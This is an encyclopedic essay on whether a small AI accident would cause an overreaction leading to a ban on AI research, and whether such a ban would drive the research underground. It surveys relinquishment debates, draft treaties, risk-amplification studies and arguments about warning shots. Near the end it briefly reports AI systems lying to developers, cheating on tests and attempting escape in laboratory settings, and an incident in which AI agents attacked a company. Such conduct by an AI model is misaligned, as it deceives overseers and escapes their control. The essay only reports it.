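# Overreaction to early AI accidents and the effects of banning AI research

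## The claim and where it came from

Critics of banning artificial intelligence (AI) research have long argued that a ban would push the work into other countries, secret state programmes, or private groups that hide from the authorities, rather than end it. Some also predict that an early AI accident will do a little harm, the public will be more frightened than the event warrants, and legislators will respond by making the research illegal.

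Here, an AI accident, or AI incident, is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its operators authorised. It is small when the direct harm is limited and recoverable. People overreact when the downsides of their response are greater than can be justified by the harm and by any evidence the accident provides about worse ones to come. That evidence has to be included, since even a harmless malfunction can be a good sign of a serious danger.

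The claim breaks into five steps:

1. A small accident causes alarm out of proportion to the danger.
2. The alarm produces a law that bans AI research.
3. Some research goes on in spite of the law.
4. That research moves abroad or goes into hiding.
5. Research in hiding is more dangerous than research in the open.

Each step can fail. A legislature may respond to public fear with only a reporting rule, and a ban may stop nearly all research. Researchers who lose the right to work in one country may continue openly in another with the same safety habits. If, for illustration, each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about one time in three.

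The claim also combines two separate questions. Whether a ban is an overreaction depends on the accident and on what people could reasonably learn from it. Whether a ban drives work underground depends on how easily researchers can hide or leave. Evidence that people panic about accidents is therefore not evidence that bans fail. Even a justified ban could leave a secret programme running, and legislators could pass a ban in needless panic and still stop the research if it needed equipment that inspectors could find.

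A ban that drove AI research into hiding could make every remaining project riskier and still lower the total risk, if few enough projects remained. To show that a ban does net harm, an opponent has to show that the added danger of hidden research outweighs the benefit of there being less research overall.

### Relinquishment, from Butler to Kurzweil

The idea of giving up a technology before it overtakes people is much older than computers. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper on 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants and would in time hold supremacy over people. He called for "war to the death" against every machine. The tone is playful, but Butler foresaw an objection that such proposals have met ever since, that nobody could carry them out. He answered that if this was so,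 the mischief was already done, and people had raised a race of beings they could not destroy. He saw the impossibility of a ban as part of the problem, while later writers have mostly used it as a reason to drop the subject.

In a 2000 article in *Wired* magazine, Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He worried about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so that a single laboratory accident could spread without limit. As precedents, he cited the United States' decision to give up developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and the treaties against biological and chemical weapons that followed in 1972 and 1993.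 He acknowledged that checking compliance would be difficult. Because companies were developing these technologies for sale, inspectors would need something similar to the arrangements for biological weapons on a far larger scale, along with scientists willing to report their colleagues.

In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) accepted the dangers, which he had helped bring to Joy's attention, but opposed abandoning the technology. He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because it resulted from a trend towards smaller parts in every branch of engineering and a great many groups with different goals were pursuing it. If governments tried to abandon so broad a field, he wrote, the work would continue underground without ethics or regulation, and "less stable, less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, would become the only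 experts.

This is the underground claim in nearly its modern form. Kurzweil spent two sentences on it and cited no historical case. The only precedent he discussed at any length, the computer virus, concerns how well defences can keep up with an existing threat, not what happens to researchers under a ban.

Kurzweil supported some narrow prohibitions, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which engineers would not build physical devices able to copy themselves in a natural environment. He also described a safeguard in which such devices would get their copying instructions from a secure central server. He wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance to help enforce these rules. He disagreed with Joy about how broad the prohibitions should be, and by his own account, his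 prediction that a ban would drive work underground applies to bans on whole fields.

A few months earlier, the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) had made a harder version of the argument. It was a reply to Joy from an organisation that promoted the technological enhancement of human beings, and it put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero. It argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to people full of hatred and ambition, and that even narrow rules would bind only those willing to follow them. It proposed instead that open societies develop the same technologies faster, so that they would have defences ready. That conclusion depends on defence keeping pace with attack as well as on bans failing, and Joy had argued that a defensive shield against self-copying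 machines might be as dangerous as the machines.

### Why a failed ban might be worse than none

The exchange with Joy covered three technologies, including AI. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Ben Goertzel and Pitt (2012) applied the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad competence of a person rather than skill at a single task. They asked whether government regulation would send AGI development to the handful of countries with more liberal policies, or underground, "where nobody can see the dangers developing". Both were working on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, so they had a stake in the answer. They acknowledged that their preference for open development was an intuition they could not prove.

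Goertzel and Pitt's analysis centers on an "AGI Sputnik", their term for a technical achievement that makes the public and policy makers think useful, human-level AGI is close, much as the Soviet satellite of 1957 made the space race real to Americans. They expected any government attempt to ban AGI research to fail, whether it came before or after such a moment, though for different reasons.

Goertzel and Pitt argued that after the Sputnik moment, some nations might ban the research out of fear, but others would see the benefits and press on. Diplomats negotiate slowly even about obvious threats such as nuclear weapons and pollution, while the technology would be advancing quickly, so every month of talks would widen the lead of the countries that had not stopped. Governments might have time to build treaties like those on nuclear weapons if the breakthrough turned out to be partly an illusion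 and a technical bottleneck delayed AGI. Even then, Goertzel and Pitt expected trouble, because states have broken the nuclear rules even though nuclear tests leave large physical traces that other countries can detect from far away. A country that cheated on an AGI ban would be much harder to catch.

They therefore concluded that an unsuccessful ban "could end up being far riskier than no ban", because research would shift from cooperative developed nations to what they called rogue nations. They conceded that this would slow the work somewhat, but feared that the first AGI would then be built by people less likely to care about ethics.

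Before the Sputnik moment, it would be hard to define what a ban on AGI covers. Narrow AI, which does one kind of task, was already earning money across the economy in 2012, and Goertzel and Pitt could find no test that would separate it from early AGI clearly enough for a statute. They asked how intelligent a search engine that understands ordinary questions, a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before a government banned it. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests of progress towards AGI and reached no definite conclusion. Goertzel and Pitt's own system, OpenCog, was also hard to classify, because it aimed at general intelligence while its separate modules also worked as narrow tools.

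A ban would also be hard to enforce. A government would struggle to stop a programmer at a hedge fund from replacing the approved statistical formula with better machine-learning code. If it capped the intelligence of video game characters, hobbyists would release illegal upgrades. If only one country slowed down, the others would have a reason to speed up.

Goertzel and Pitt looked for a historical counterexample but could think of no advanced economy that had held back a loosely defined technology with near-term benefits in many industries because of speculative long-term risks. Nuclear power came closest, but its economic benefit was modest, it belonged to one sector, everyone knew what the rules covered, and its risks were immediate.

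The rush of rival nations that Goertzel and Pitt predicted is less certain if a ban follows an accident. In their scenario the trigger is a success, which shows the benefits of AGI, whereas an accident would show the danger, perhaps to other governments as well. Although they were the first to set out at length why a failed ban would be dangerous, they thought a ban "very unlikely" at any stage, so their paper does not support the prediction that alarm leads to prohibition.

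Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed the field and collected the arguments on each side in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. They considered regulation and relinquishment separately and reached opposite conclusions on the two.

For regulation, they described boards that would review AGI research much as ethics boards review medical studies, with powers ranging from supervision to funding limits to complete bans. The most detailed plan they found was Grant Wilson's proposal for a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research had reached a "reasonable level of concern". If it had, states would have to regulate or temporarily prohibit it.

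The obstacles Sotala and Yampolskiy listed are largely those of the displacement argument. One country that stays out might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and limits in one place could encourage faster work in another. James Miller, whose work they cite, thought most nations would break a treaty because AGI programmes would be so easy to hide. Sotala and Yampolskiy added that developers will follow only the letter of the rules if they regard them as a nuisance and the fears behind them as overblown, so governments have to persuade researchers as well as one another.

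The survey is more balanced on secrecy than the earlier papers. Several writers had argued that a team could build AGI unnoticed far more easily than a state could build a nuclear weapon. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that leading-edge research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. They also reported Gwern Branwen's argument that progress in computing depends on a few expensive, centralised chip factories, which governments could regulate and nobody could build in secret. Anthony Berglas had once proposed outlawing more powerful processors, but had since come to think that restricting hardware would not work.

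Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured regulation, despite the difficulties, because states had brought many technologies under international rules and because an AGI arms race seemed to them "one of the worst possible scenarios". They rejected relinquishment. The environmental writer Bill McKibben had pointed to China giving up seafaring in the 1400s, Japan giving up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries abandoning the pesticide DDT, CFC refrigerants, and genetically modified crops. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that China now has a navy, that Japan fought in the Second World War, that DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, and that American farmers grow modified crops widely. They also cited James Hughes, who argued that outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries.

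They concluded that no general, multi-use technology comparable to AGI had ever been given up "for good". That is a demanding standard, because a prohibition that lasted for some generations and then lapsed would fail it, even though it would be a success for anyone who wanted time to make the technology safe.

### From argument to draft treaty

For most of this history, nobody with any power was proposing a ban, and the question of where the research would go was hypothetical. That changed on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, released a one-sentence public statement on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reprinted it in full. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus"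 that developers will develop it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures. The signatories included eight Nobel laureates, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that Prince Harry and Meghan also signed. In the text, the signatories ask for a halt because of a danger they expect, not because of an accident. They signed before the AI incidents of 2026, so the statement is a poor example of panic after a small mishap.

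The old reply reappeared within three days in Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an opinion article which argued that under a ban "only outlaws will develop it". It predicted that if the West banned the research, China would speed up, North Korea or Iran might work in secret, and criminals might build black-market systems from leaked code. This forecast assumes a ban that covers only the West. The author also believes that creating superintelligent successors is a cosmic duty, and would oppose a ban even if it worked. As evidence that such efforts are futile, the article notes that laboratories ignored the institute's 2023 open letter, which asked them to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. But the letter was only a request, so the laboratories' response is weak evidence of how they would behave under a law with penalties.

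In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published a detailed plan for such a law. Sotala had worked at the same institute when he cowrote the 2015 survey. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the annotated text of a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe its numbers as best guesses and expect that governments would in practice split it into several agreements.

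The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. The main limit would be on training, the computation by which an AI system learns from data, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The coalition would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The ceiling is therefore lower than the computation used to train systems that the public could already use when they wrote. They set it low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because better methods make the same amount of computation yield more capable systems every year.

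To enforce the limit, the coalition would find and track the specialised chips needed for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI of the day. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity data, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.

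Even with limits on chips, researchers could keep improving algorithms and reach the same capability with less hardware. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would help people evade the monitoring. Scher and colleagues want the ban to be as narrow as possible and point to the restrictions that states already place on nuclear and chemical weapons research.

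They accept much of the displacement argument. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere would hold until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. They therefore conclude that a halt has to cover every country, and they make assurance against secret projects one of the main purposes of the agreement. Kurzweil, and Goertzel and Pitt, started from much the same fear but decided against broad bans. The two sides disagree about whether inspectors can find secret AI research.

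Inspectors who count chips and operations also avoid the problem of definition that Goertzel and Pitt raised in 2012, because they do not need to decide whether a program is narrow or general. But this covers only half of the treaty. Someone still has to judge which research on algorithms "advances toward" superintelligence, and the workshop of experts could not make a similar judgment.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They grant that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies, but make an exception for superintelligence because it might kill everyone. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

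Much therefore depends on whether a treaty is the right remedy, but the public argument on that question has been thin. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that did most to popularise the demand for a treaty. It finds that the book argues for the danger at length but gives far less support to two further claims: that a treaty in particular is the best way to avert catastrophe, and that states must adopt it now. The underground objection challenges the first of these two claims.

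### What a ban forbids, and for how long

People use the word "ban" for several different laws, and each leaves a different way round.

A ban on research forbids work such as testing a new training algorithm, regardless of how the researcher plans to use the results. The 2025 draft treaty includes such a ban. Of the kinds of ban, this one is the most open to the objection that it would drive research underground, because some of the forbidden work may need little more than knowledge and an ordinary computer.

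A ban on systems forbids anyone to build or run AI above a stated size or capability. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft that borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, caps the computation that goes into a system. Anyone evading the cap would need a large stock of chips and the power to run them. A ban on a system that does not yet exist tends to become a ban on the research that leads to it. One treaty text, reproduced in the 2026 paper on frontier safety decisions, forbids states to develop superintelligence and also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards it, on the ground that nobody can tell when further progress would produce it.

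A ban on uses forbids an application of AI, such as trading on financial markets, but allows research. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an objection by Hughes to the biological weapons precedent that depends on this distinction. States gave up the weapons but kept the peaceful research, including work on vaccines, and Hughes saw no equally clear line between safe and dangerous work on AGI.

A ban on funding withdraws public money but leaves the research legal, so nobody has a reason to hide it. Scientists who want to continue look for a private sponsor. Where companies already pay for most of the work, such a ban would change little.

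A moratorium, or pause, ends on a set date or when stated conditions are met, while a ban in the strict sense has no planned end. Signatories of the October 2025 statement disagree about whether it called for a ban. Russell wrote, in a comment in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* (2025), that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023.

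The demand is formally a moratorium because it has conditions for ending. But it doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agree or when the public has consented, and a halt that no one has the authority to lift works like a ban. Philip Hunt, a Labour member of the British House of Lords, uses "moratorium" and "prohibition" for the same thing in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026). He answers the fear that countries would defect by arguing that no country gains from losing control of its own military systems, and he cites the arms treaties of the 1980s and 1990s as proof that rivals can agree.

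The length of a halt probably affects how many people try to evade it. A laboratory that expects to resume in six months can keep its staff and give them other work until then. Scher and colleagues describe a halt that could last for decades, longer than most scientific careers. A researcher facing that has to change fields, move to a country outside the agreement or carry on in secret.

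## How a small accident becomes a large alarm, and when the alarm is excessive

The first step in the claim is that a small accident frightens people more than the danger warrants. Social scientists have studied such accidents since the 1970s, mostly in nuclear power and the chemical industry. Their work explains why the level of alarm often doesn't match the damage, but it doesn't settle how often the alarm is a mistake.

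### Dread, unfamiliarity and signal value

Paul Slovic and other psychologists asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether an accident could kill many people at once, and how well scientists understand the danger. Much of the variation in the answers reflected two factors, dread of hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed, and unease about hazards that are new, invisible and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it, even if it had killed few people so far. Slovic summarised this work in *Perception of risk* (1987), partly to help officials anticipate public reactions.

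These qualities also affect what people infer from an accident. Risk analysts had tried to model the social impact of an accident as a function of the number of deaths, N, usually N^α. If α is 1.5, one crash that kills 100 people counts ten times as much as 100 crashes that kill one person each. A 1984 paper, *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, rejected all formulas based only on deaths, because accidents are also signals of future trouble. An accident that kills nobody scores zero in these formulas, but it can have immense consequences if it convinces people that worse ones are likely.

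*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) compares a train wreck with a mishap in a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains. A mishap in a reactor or laboratory may hurt nobody and still cause great concern if people take it to mean that those in charge do not understand or control the technology. An accident's signal value is what people infer from it about the chance of worse ones.

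People also judge a hazard by how officials and experts behave. They may conclude that managers are hiding something if a regulator resigns on grounds of conscience, or that nobody understands the hazard if experts argue over a study. Even reassurance can backfire, since a regulator who explains that a contaminant in the water supply is a very low risk compared with others may sound as if he does not care who gets hurt. By the same reasoning, an accident should cause less alarm when people know the technology well and its operators can explain what went wrong.

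### How the news grows as it travels

Kasperson and colleagues fit signal value into a larger account of how alarm spreads. The process begins with an event or a report of one, and the news then passes through "amplification stations", which include scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and circles of friends. People at each station select part of what they hear, interpret it, attach values to it and pass on a changed version. Alarm tends to grow when coverage is heavy, experts dispute the facts, reports are dramatic, or the words call up strong images, as "dump" does for a waste site. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which a message on a controversial topic became more alarming as people passed it along a chain.

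The consequences of an accident spread from the victims to the company responsible, then to its industry and sometimes to unrelated technologies. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers were at first delighted, but then people around the world cut their consumption of the cheese by more than a quarter, regardless of who made it. The response can also add to physical danger. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

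Public concern can affect experts too. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain, when people were very worried about contaminated food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on food and water, though it knew that leaded petrol was another significant source of exposure. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about tainted food from the start and little about exposure through the air.

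Direct experience can reduce alarm, as it does for people who drive every day. Reassuring news coverage seems to do less. Kasperson and colleagues cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that scaring people is much easier than "unscaring" them.

Many serious hazards cause little alarm. Kasperson and colleagues list indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, which are potent carcinogens found in peanut butter. They call this attenuation and warn that it can lead people to do too little about such hazards. They presented their framework as an early sketch and did not claim that it could predict which events would cause an outcry. Researchers in this field tend to pick cases in which a minor event had major consequences, so their case studies cannot show how often this happens.

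### Why people join in

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 2007; first published in 1999) explains why alarm can lead to more alarm. Its explanation starts from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, and examples come easily after a well-publicised accident.

Someone who knows little about a hazard may sensibly treat other people's alarm as evidence. Others then treat that person's alarm as evidence, and a belief can spread through a population even though hardly anyone has checked it. Kuran and Sunstein call this an informational cascade. In a reputational cascade, people express a belief, or keep quiet about their doubts, because they want approval. The two usually reinforce each other, and Kuran and Sunstein call the combination an availability cascade. It can happen without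 anyone being irrational. Campaigners, companies or officials may also set one off deliberately by keeping particular cases in the news.

Kuran and Sunstein's most detailed example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in New York State where the Hooker Chemical Company buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste between 1942 and 1953. A neighbourhood of more than 200 houses later grew up around it. After the canal overflowed in 1976, newspapers printed residents' fears of burned children and undrinkable water. The EPA confirmed low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements but reported that they were not threatening. Local health officials published test results without explaining what the numbers meant, so the results reassured nobody. Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, went door to door to organise protests and told residents to report every suspected symptom.

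In August 1978 the state health commissioner declared an emergency and asked for the temporary relocation of 25 pregnant women and children under two. Gibbs demanded to know what the dump would do to everyone else. The governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. Some scientists soon said that the dangers were overblown, but anyone who questioned the alarming health studies risked fierce criticism. Studies that reported miscarriages and chromosome damage made national news before other scientists discredited them. In 1980 a panel of experts endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but this had little effect on events. President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families that May, and Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste sites the same year.

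EPA officials had been drafting a law like Superfund before the outcry, so the alarm helped it pass but did not create the idea. Superfund dealt with cleaning up waste. Even after two years of national fear, Congress did not outlaw making chemicals, which would have been closer to what the claim about AI research predicts.

To dampen harmful cascades, Kuran and Sunstein propose peer review and cost-benefit analysis of new rules, stronger protection of civil servants from public pressure, and a public database of scientific information on risks. They do not want to suppress public campaigns, which often draw attention to neglected problems. They also admit that the vivid stories they open with exploit their readers' reliance on the availability heuristic.

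### Reactions to machine error

These theories predate modern AI. Experiments on how people react to mistakes by machines give more direct evidence, though the results are mixed.

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, reports five experiments on forecasting tasks, such as predicting how well business students would do. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts, while others watched a person, both or neither. They then chose whether to stake their pay on the model's next forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

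Later work showed that the aversion has limits. In 2018 the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This finding is compatible with the aversion if people trust machines at first but quickly lose that trust once they see an error.

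Whether people judge other AI systems by one system's failure matters more for the claim about bans. Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung (2023) tested this in *Algorithmic Transference*, with 13 preregistered studies and 3,724 participants. Participants read about a mistake in a public service, such as the allocation of benefits, made by either an AI system or an official. They generalised more from the AI system's failure to other AI systems than from the official's failure to other officials. The researchers traced the difference to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are. They regard this as overgeneralising, and it often is, but a fault in one product is good evidence of a fault in another that runs on the same underlying model.

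Studies of car crashes disagree about whether people judge machines more harshly than human drivers. In five experiments, Peng Liu, Yong Du and Zhigang Xu (2019) described similar crashes to participants, who judged them more severe when the car was self-driving. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked about crashes that killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control of the car. When only one of the two had made an error, participants put more blame on whichever had made it. When both had, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public might underreact to faults in automated cars.

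These experiments all measured trust, blame or perceived severity. None measured support for a ban on research, so applying their results to the second step of the claim requires a large inference.

Recent surveys suggest that concern about AI can grow without any accident. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of representative samples of the Swiss population before and after the launch of ChatGPT, in early 2022 (1,514 people) and the summer of 2023 (1,488). The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in decisions rose from 23 to 30 per cent, and the share who wanted people alone to decide rose from 18 to 26 per cent. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations described. The share of Swiss news that mentioned AI roughly tripled as the technology spread, which fits the idea that the volume of coverage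 itself increases concern. But a comparison of two dates cannot rule out other causes.

Argument alone can also change people's views, at least briefly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after a talk and question session at Harvard in March 2026 by Nate Soares, coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

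That pattern fits the idea that unfamiliarity makes people easier to alarm, but the sample is small and the audience chose to attend. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two researchers. Most people, 61 per cent, did not change their answer.

### When alarm is excessive

Risk researchers disagree about whether the public is making a mistake in such cases. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk which society distorts. They see amplification partly as a correction, because technical estimates leave out real harms such as lost trust in institutions. Sunstein (2001), reviewing Slovic's work in *The Laws of Fear*, concludes that people make many mistakes in thinking about risk. Deciding between these views in a particular case requires a way to work out how much an incident should change people's minds.

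Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, provides a standard for judging whether alarm is excessive. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous, meaning that it will eventually cause a catastrophe, and then an incident occurs. Such an incident had a 50 per cent chance of happening by now if the technology is dangerous, and a 10 per cent chance if it is safe.

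Imagine 1,000 technologies like this one. Fifty are dangerous, and 25 of those have the incident. The other 950 are safe, and 95 of those have it. Of the 120 technologies with an incident, 25 are dangerous, which is about 21 per cent:

P(dangerous | incident) = (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.025 / 0.12 ≈ 0.21

The estimate quadruples because the incident is five times as likely if the technology is dangerous as if it is not. The amount of damage does not affect the calculation, so if the incident were equally likely either way, the estimate should stay at 5 per cent however much harm was done. By the same rule, the same period without an incident should lower the estimate to about 2.8 per cent.

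The starting point makes a large difference, as the table shows.

| Estimate before the incident | After, if equally likely either way | After, if twice as likely when dangerous | After, if five times as likely when dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 83% |

Both of the higher starting points correspond to real estimates. Kestin and Soares report that the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for their own audience before the talk. Two people who start from such different estimates can agree completely on what an incident shows and still disagree about whether a drastic response is excessive.

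It is harder to say how much more likely an AI incident is if the technology is dangerous than if it is safe, because nobody has a record of safe and dangerous kinds of AI to compare. When millions of people use a system, some malfunction is nearly certain either way, so we learn almost nothing from the fact that one occurred. We learn more from a specific behaviour that critics predicted and developers did not expect. If people say in advance which incidents would change their minds, it is harder for anyone, including them, to choose a convenient interpretation later.

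The calculation also shows how a cascade can make alarm excessive. If a woman who starts at 5 per cent hears three friends express alarm and treats each as a separate incident of the kind above, she will end at 87 per cent. But if all three friends read the same news story, she has counted one piece of evidence three times and should have stopped at 21 per cent.

People probably don't revise their fears this way. Smith and Michaels compared what people thought of the health risks of nuclear power plants in 1984 and in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster. They found that Bayes' rule did not clearly explain how these opinions changed. People seemed to confuse the fact that an accident had happened with how severe it was.

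Even with a correct estimate of the danger, whether a law is excessive depends on how much it costs and how far it reduces the danger. Suppose a law would halve the chance of catastrophe. If the incident raised that chance from 5 per cent to about 20 per cent, the most the law could be worth rose from 2.5 per cent of the catastrophe's cost to about 10 per cent. A law that costs 5 per cent of the catastrophe would have been excessive before the incident but is justified now, while one that costs 20 per cent is still excessive. An expensive law is also an overreaction when a much cheaper one would reduce the danger almost as much. A ban that pushed research into hiding might reduce the danger by far less than half, or increase it.

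A strong reaction to an accident may therefore be justified even if the damage was small. To show that the reaction was excessive, a critic has to show either that the accident would have been about as likely if the technology were safe, or that the drawbacks of the response outweighed the reduction in danger.

### Whether anyone will heed a warning shot

The term "warning shot" often refers to a limited incident that reveals a larger danger in time for people to act. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether to expect such incidents and what good they would do.

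Some people expect AI accidents to create the political will to restrict AI research. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022), lc, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, imagined a large technology company releasing an AI agent that customers install in household devices, infrastructure or military equipment. A group of these agents then turns on people and kills many of them. Because everyone would know which company was responsible, politicians would compete to condemn it, the company would shut down its AI research, and Congress would create a regulator like the one for medicines. In lc's view, the public thinks nuclear meltdowns should never happen, and would treat an AI disaster the same way.

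That prediction is about a major disaster. In the comments on the post, Bucky agreed that a large AI disaster would bring strong regulation and international agreements, but feared that small disasters were more likely and would not have this effect. Rob Bensinger found the title too confident. He thought a warning shot might either delay advanced AI or hasten it, and would rescue only a civilisation that was already close to handling the problem well, which lc accepted. Donald Hobson doubted that people would even agree on the cause. He suggested that if a nuclear warhead went off in a city, some experts might blame an AI system while others blamed hackers, terrorists or an accident, and that the story would no longer be news by the time the evidence was convincing. Jackson Wagner thought a shock would stop the most advanced projects for a while, but that others would then build the technology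 anyway, perhaps in other countries or in secret.

Others think an accident is valuable mainly for giving engineers a real failure to take apart, reproduce under controlled conditions and learn to prevent, rather than for its political effect. Plane crash investigators work this way, and they don't need a frightened public, because everyone already wants aircraft to be safe. People who hold this view have a further reason to oppose a broad ban after a small accident, because the ban could stop the work engineers need to do to learn from it.

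*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, casts doubt on both hopes. It starts with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. The supplement argues that AI developers cannot trace failures this way because they train their systems instead of designing each part. When a system misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. If that is right, engineers will learn less from an AI accident than from a plane crash, though they may still learn which circumstances produce it.

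The supplement is equally doubtful about the politics. AI systems had already lied to their developers, cheated on tests and tried to escape in laboratory settings, and the response was "a collective shrug". Each new incident is only a little worse than the last, so it never seems like news. A clear disaster would also probably come from a fairly weak system, and companies could cite it as a reason to build better AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. The supplement points out that there was no worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even after COVID-19 killed millions of people and left an unresolved argument over whether the virus had leaked from a laboratory.

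But the supplement also describes how a minor accident could lead to a ban. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Politicians who were already worried about superintelligence could use a minor AI catastrophe in the same way. This is very close to the overreaction that critics of a ban fear, except that the supplement presents the ban as a good outcome. On this account, whether people in government have a ban ready matters more than the size of the accident.

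The supplement is part of a campaign for an immediate halt, which gives it a reason to stress that nobody should wait for a clearer warning. It also dates from August 2025, almost a year before AI agents from OpenAI attacked the company Hugging Face.

### The charge of moral panic

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes the current alarm about AI as a moral panic, meaning public outrage that far exceeds the objective harm. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's model, the press exaggerates a fairly minor incident, public figures condemn the people responsible as a threat to society, experts offer remedies, and the authorities respond with surveillance, punishment or new laws. Those measures often outlast the panic.

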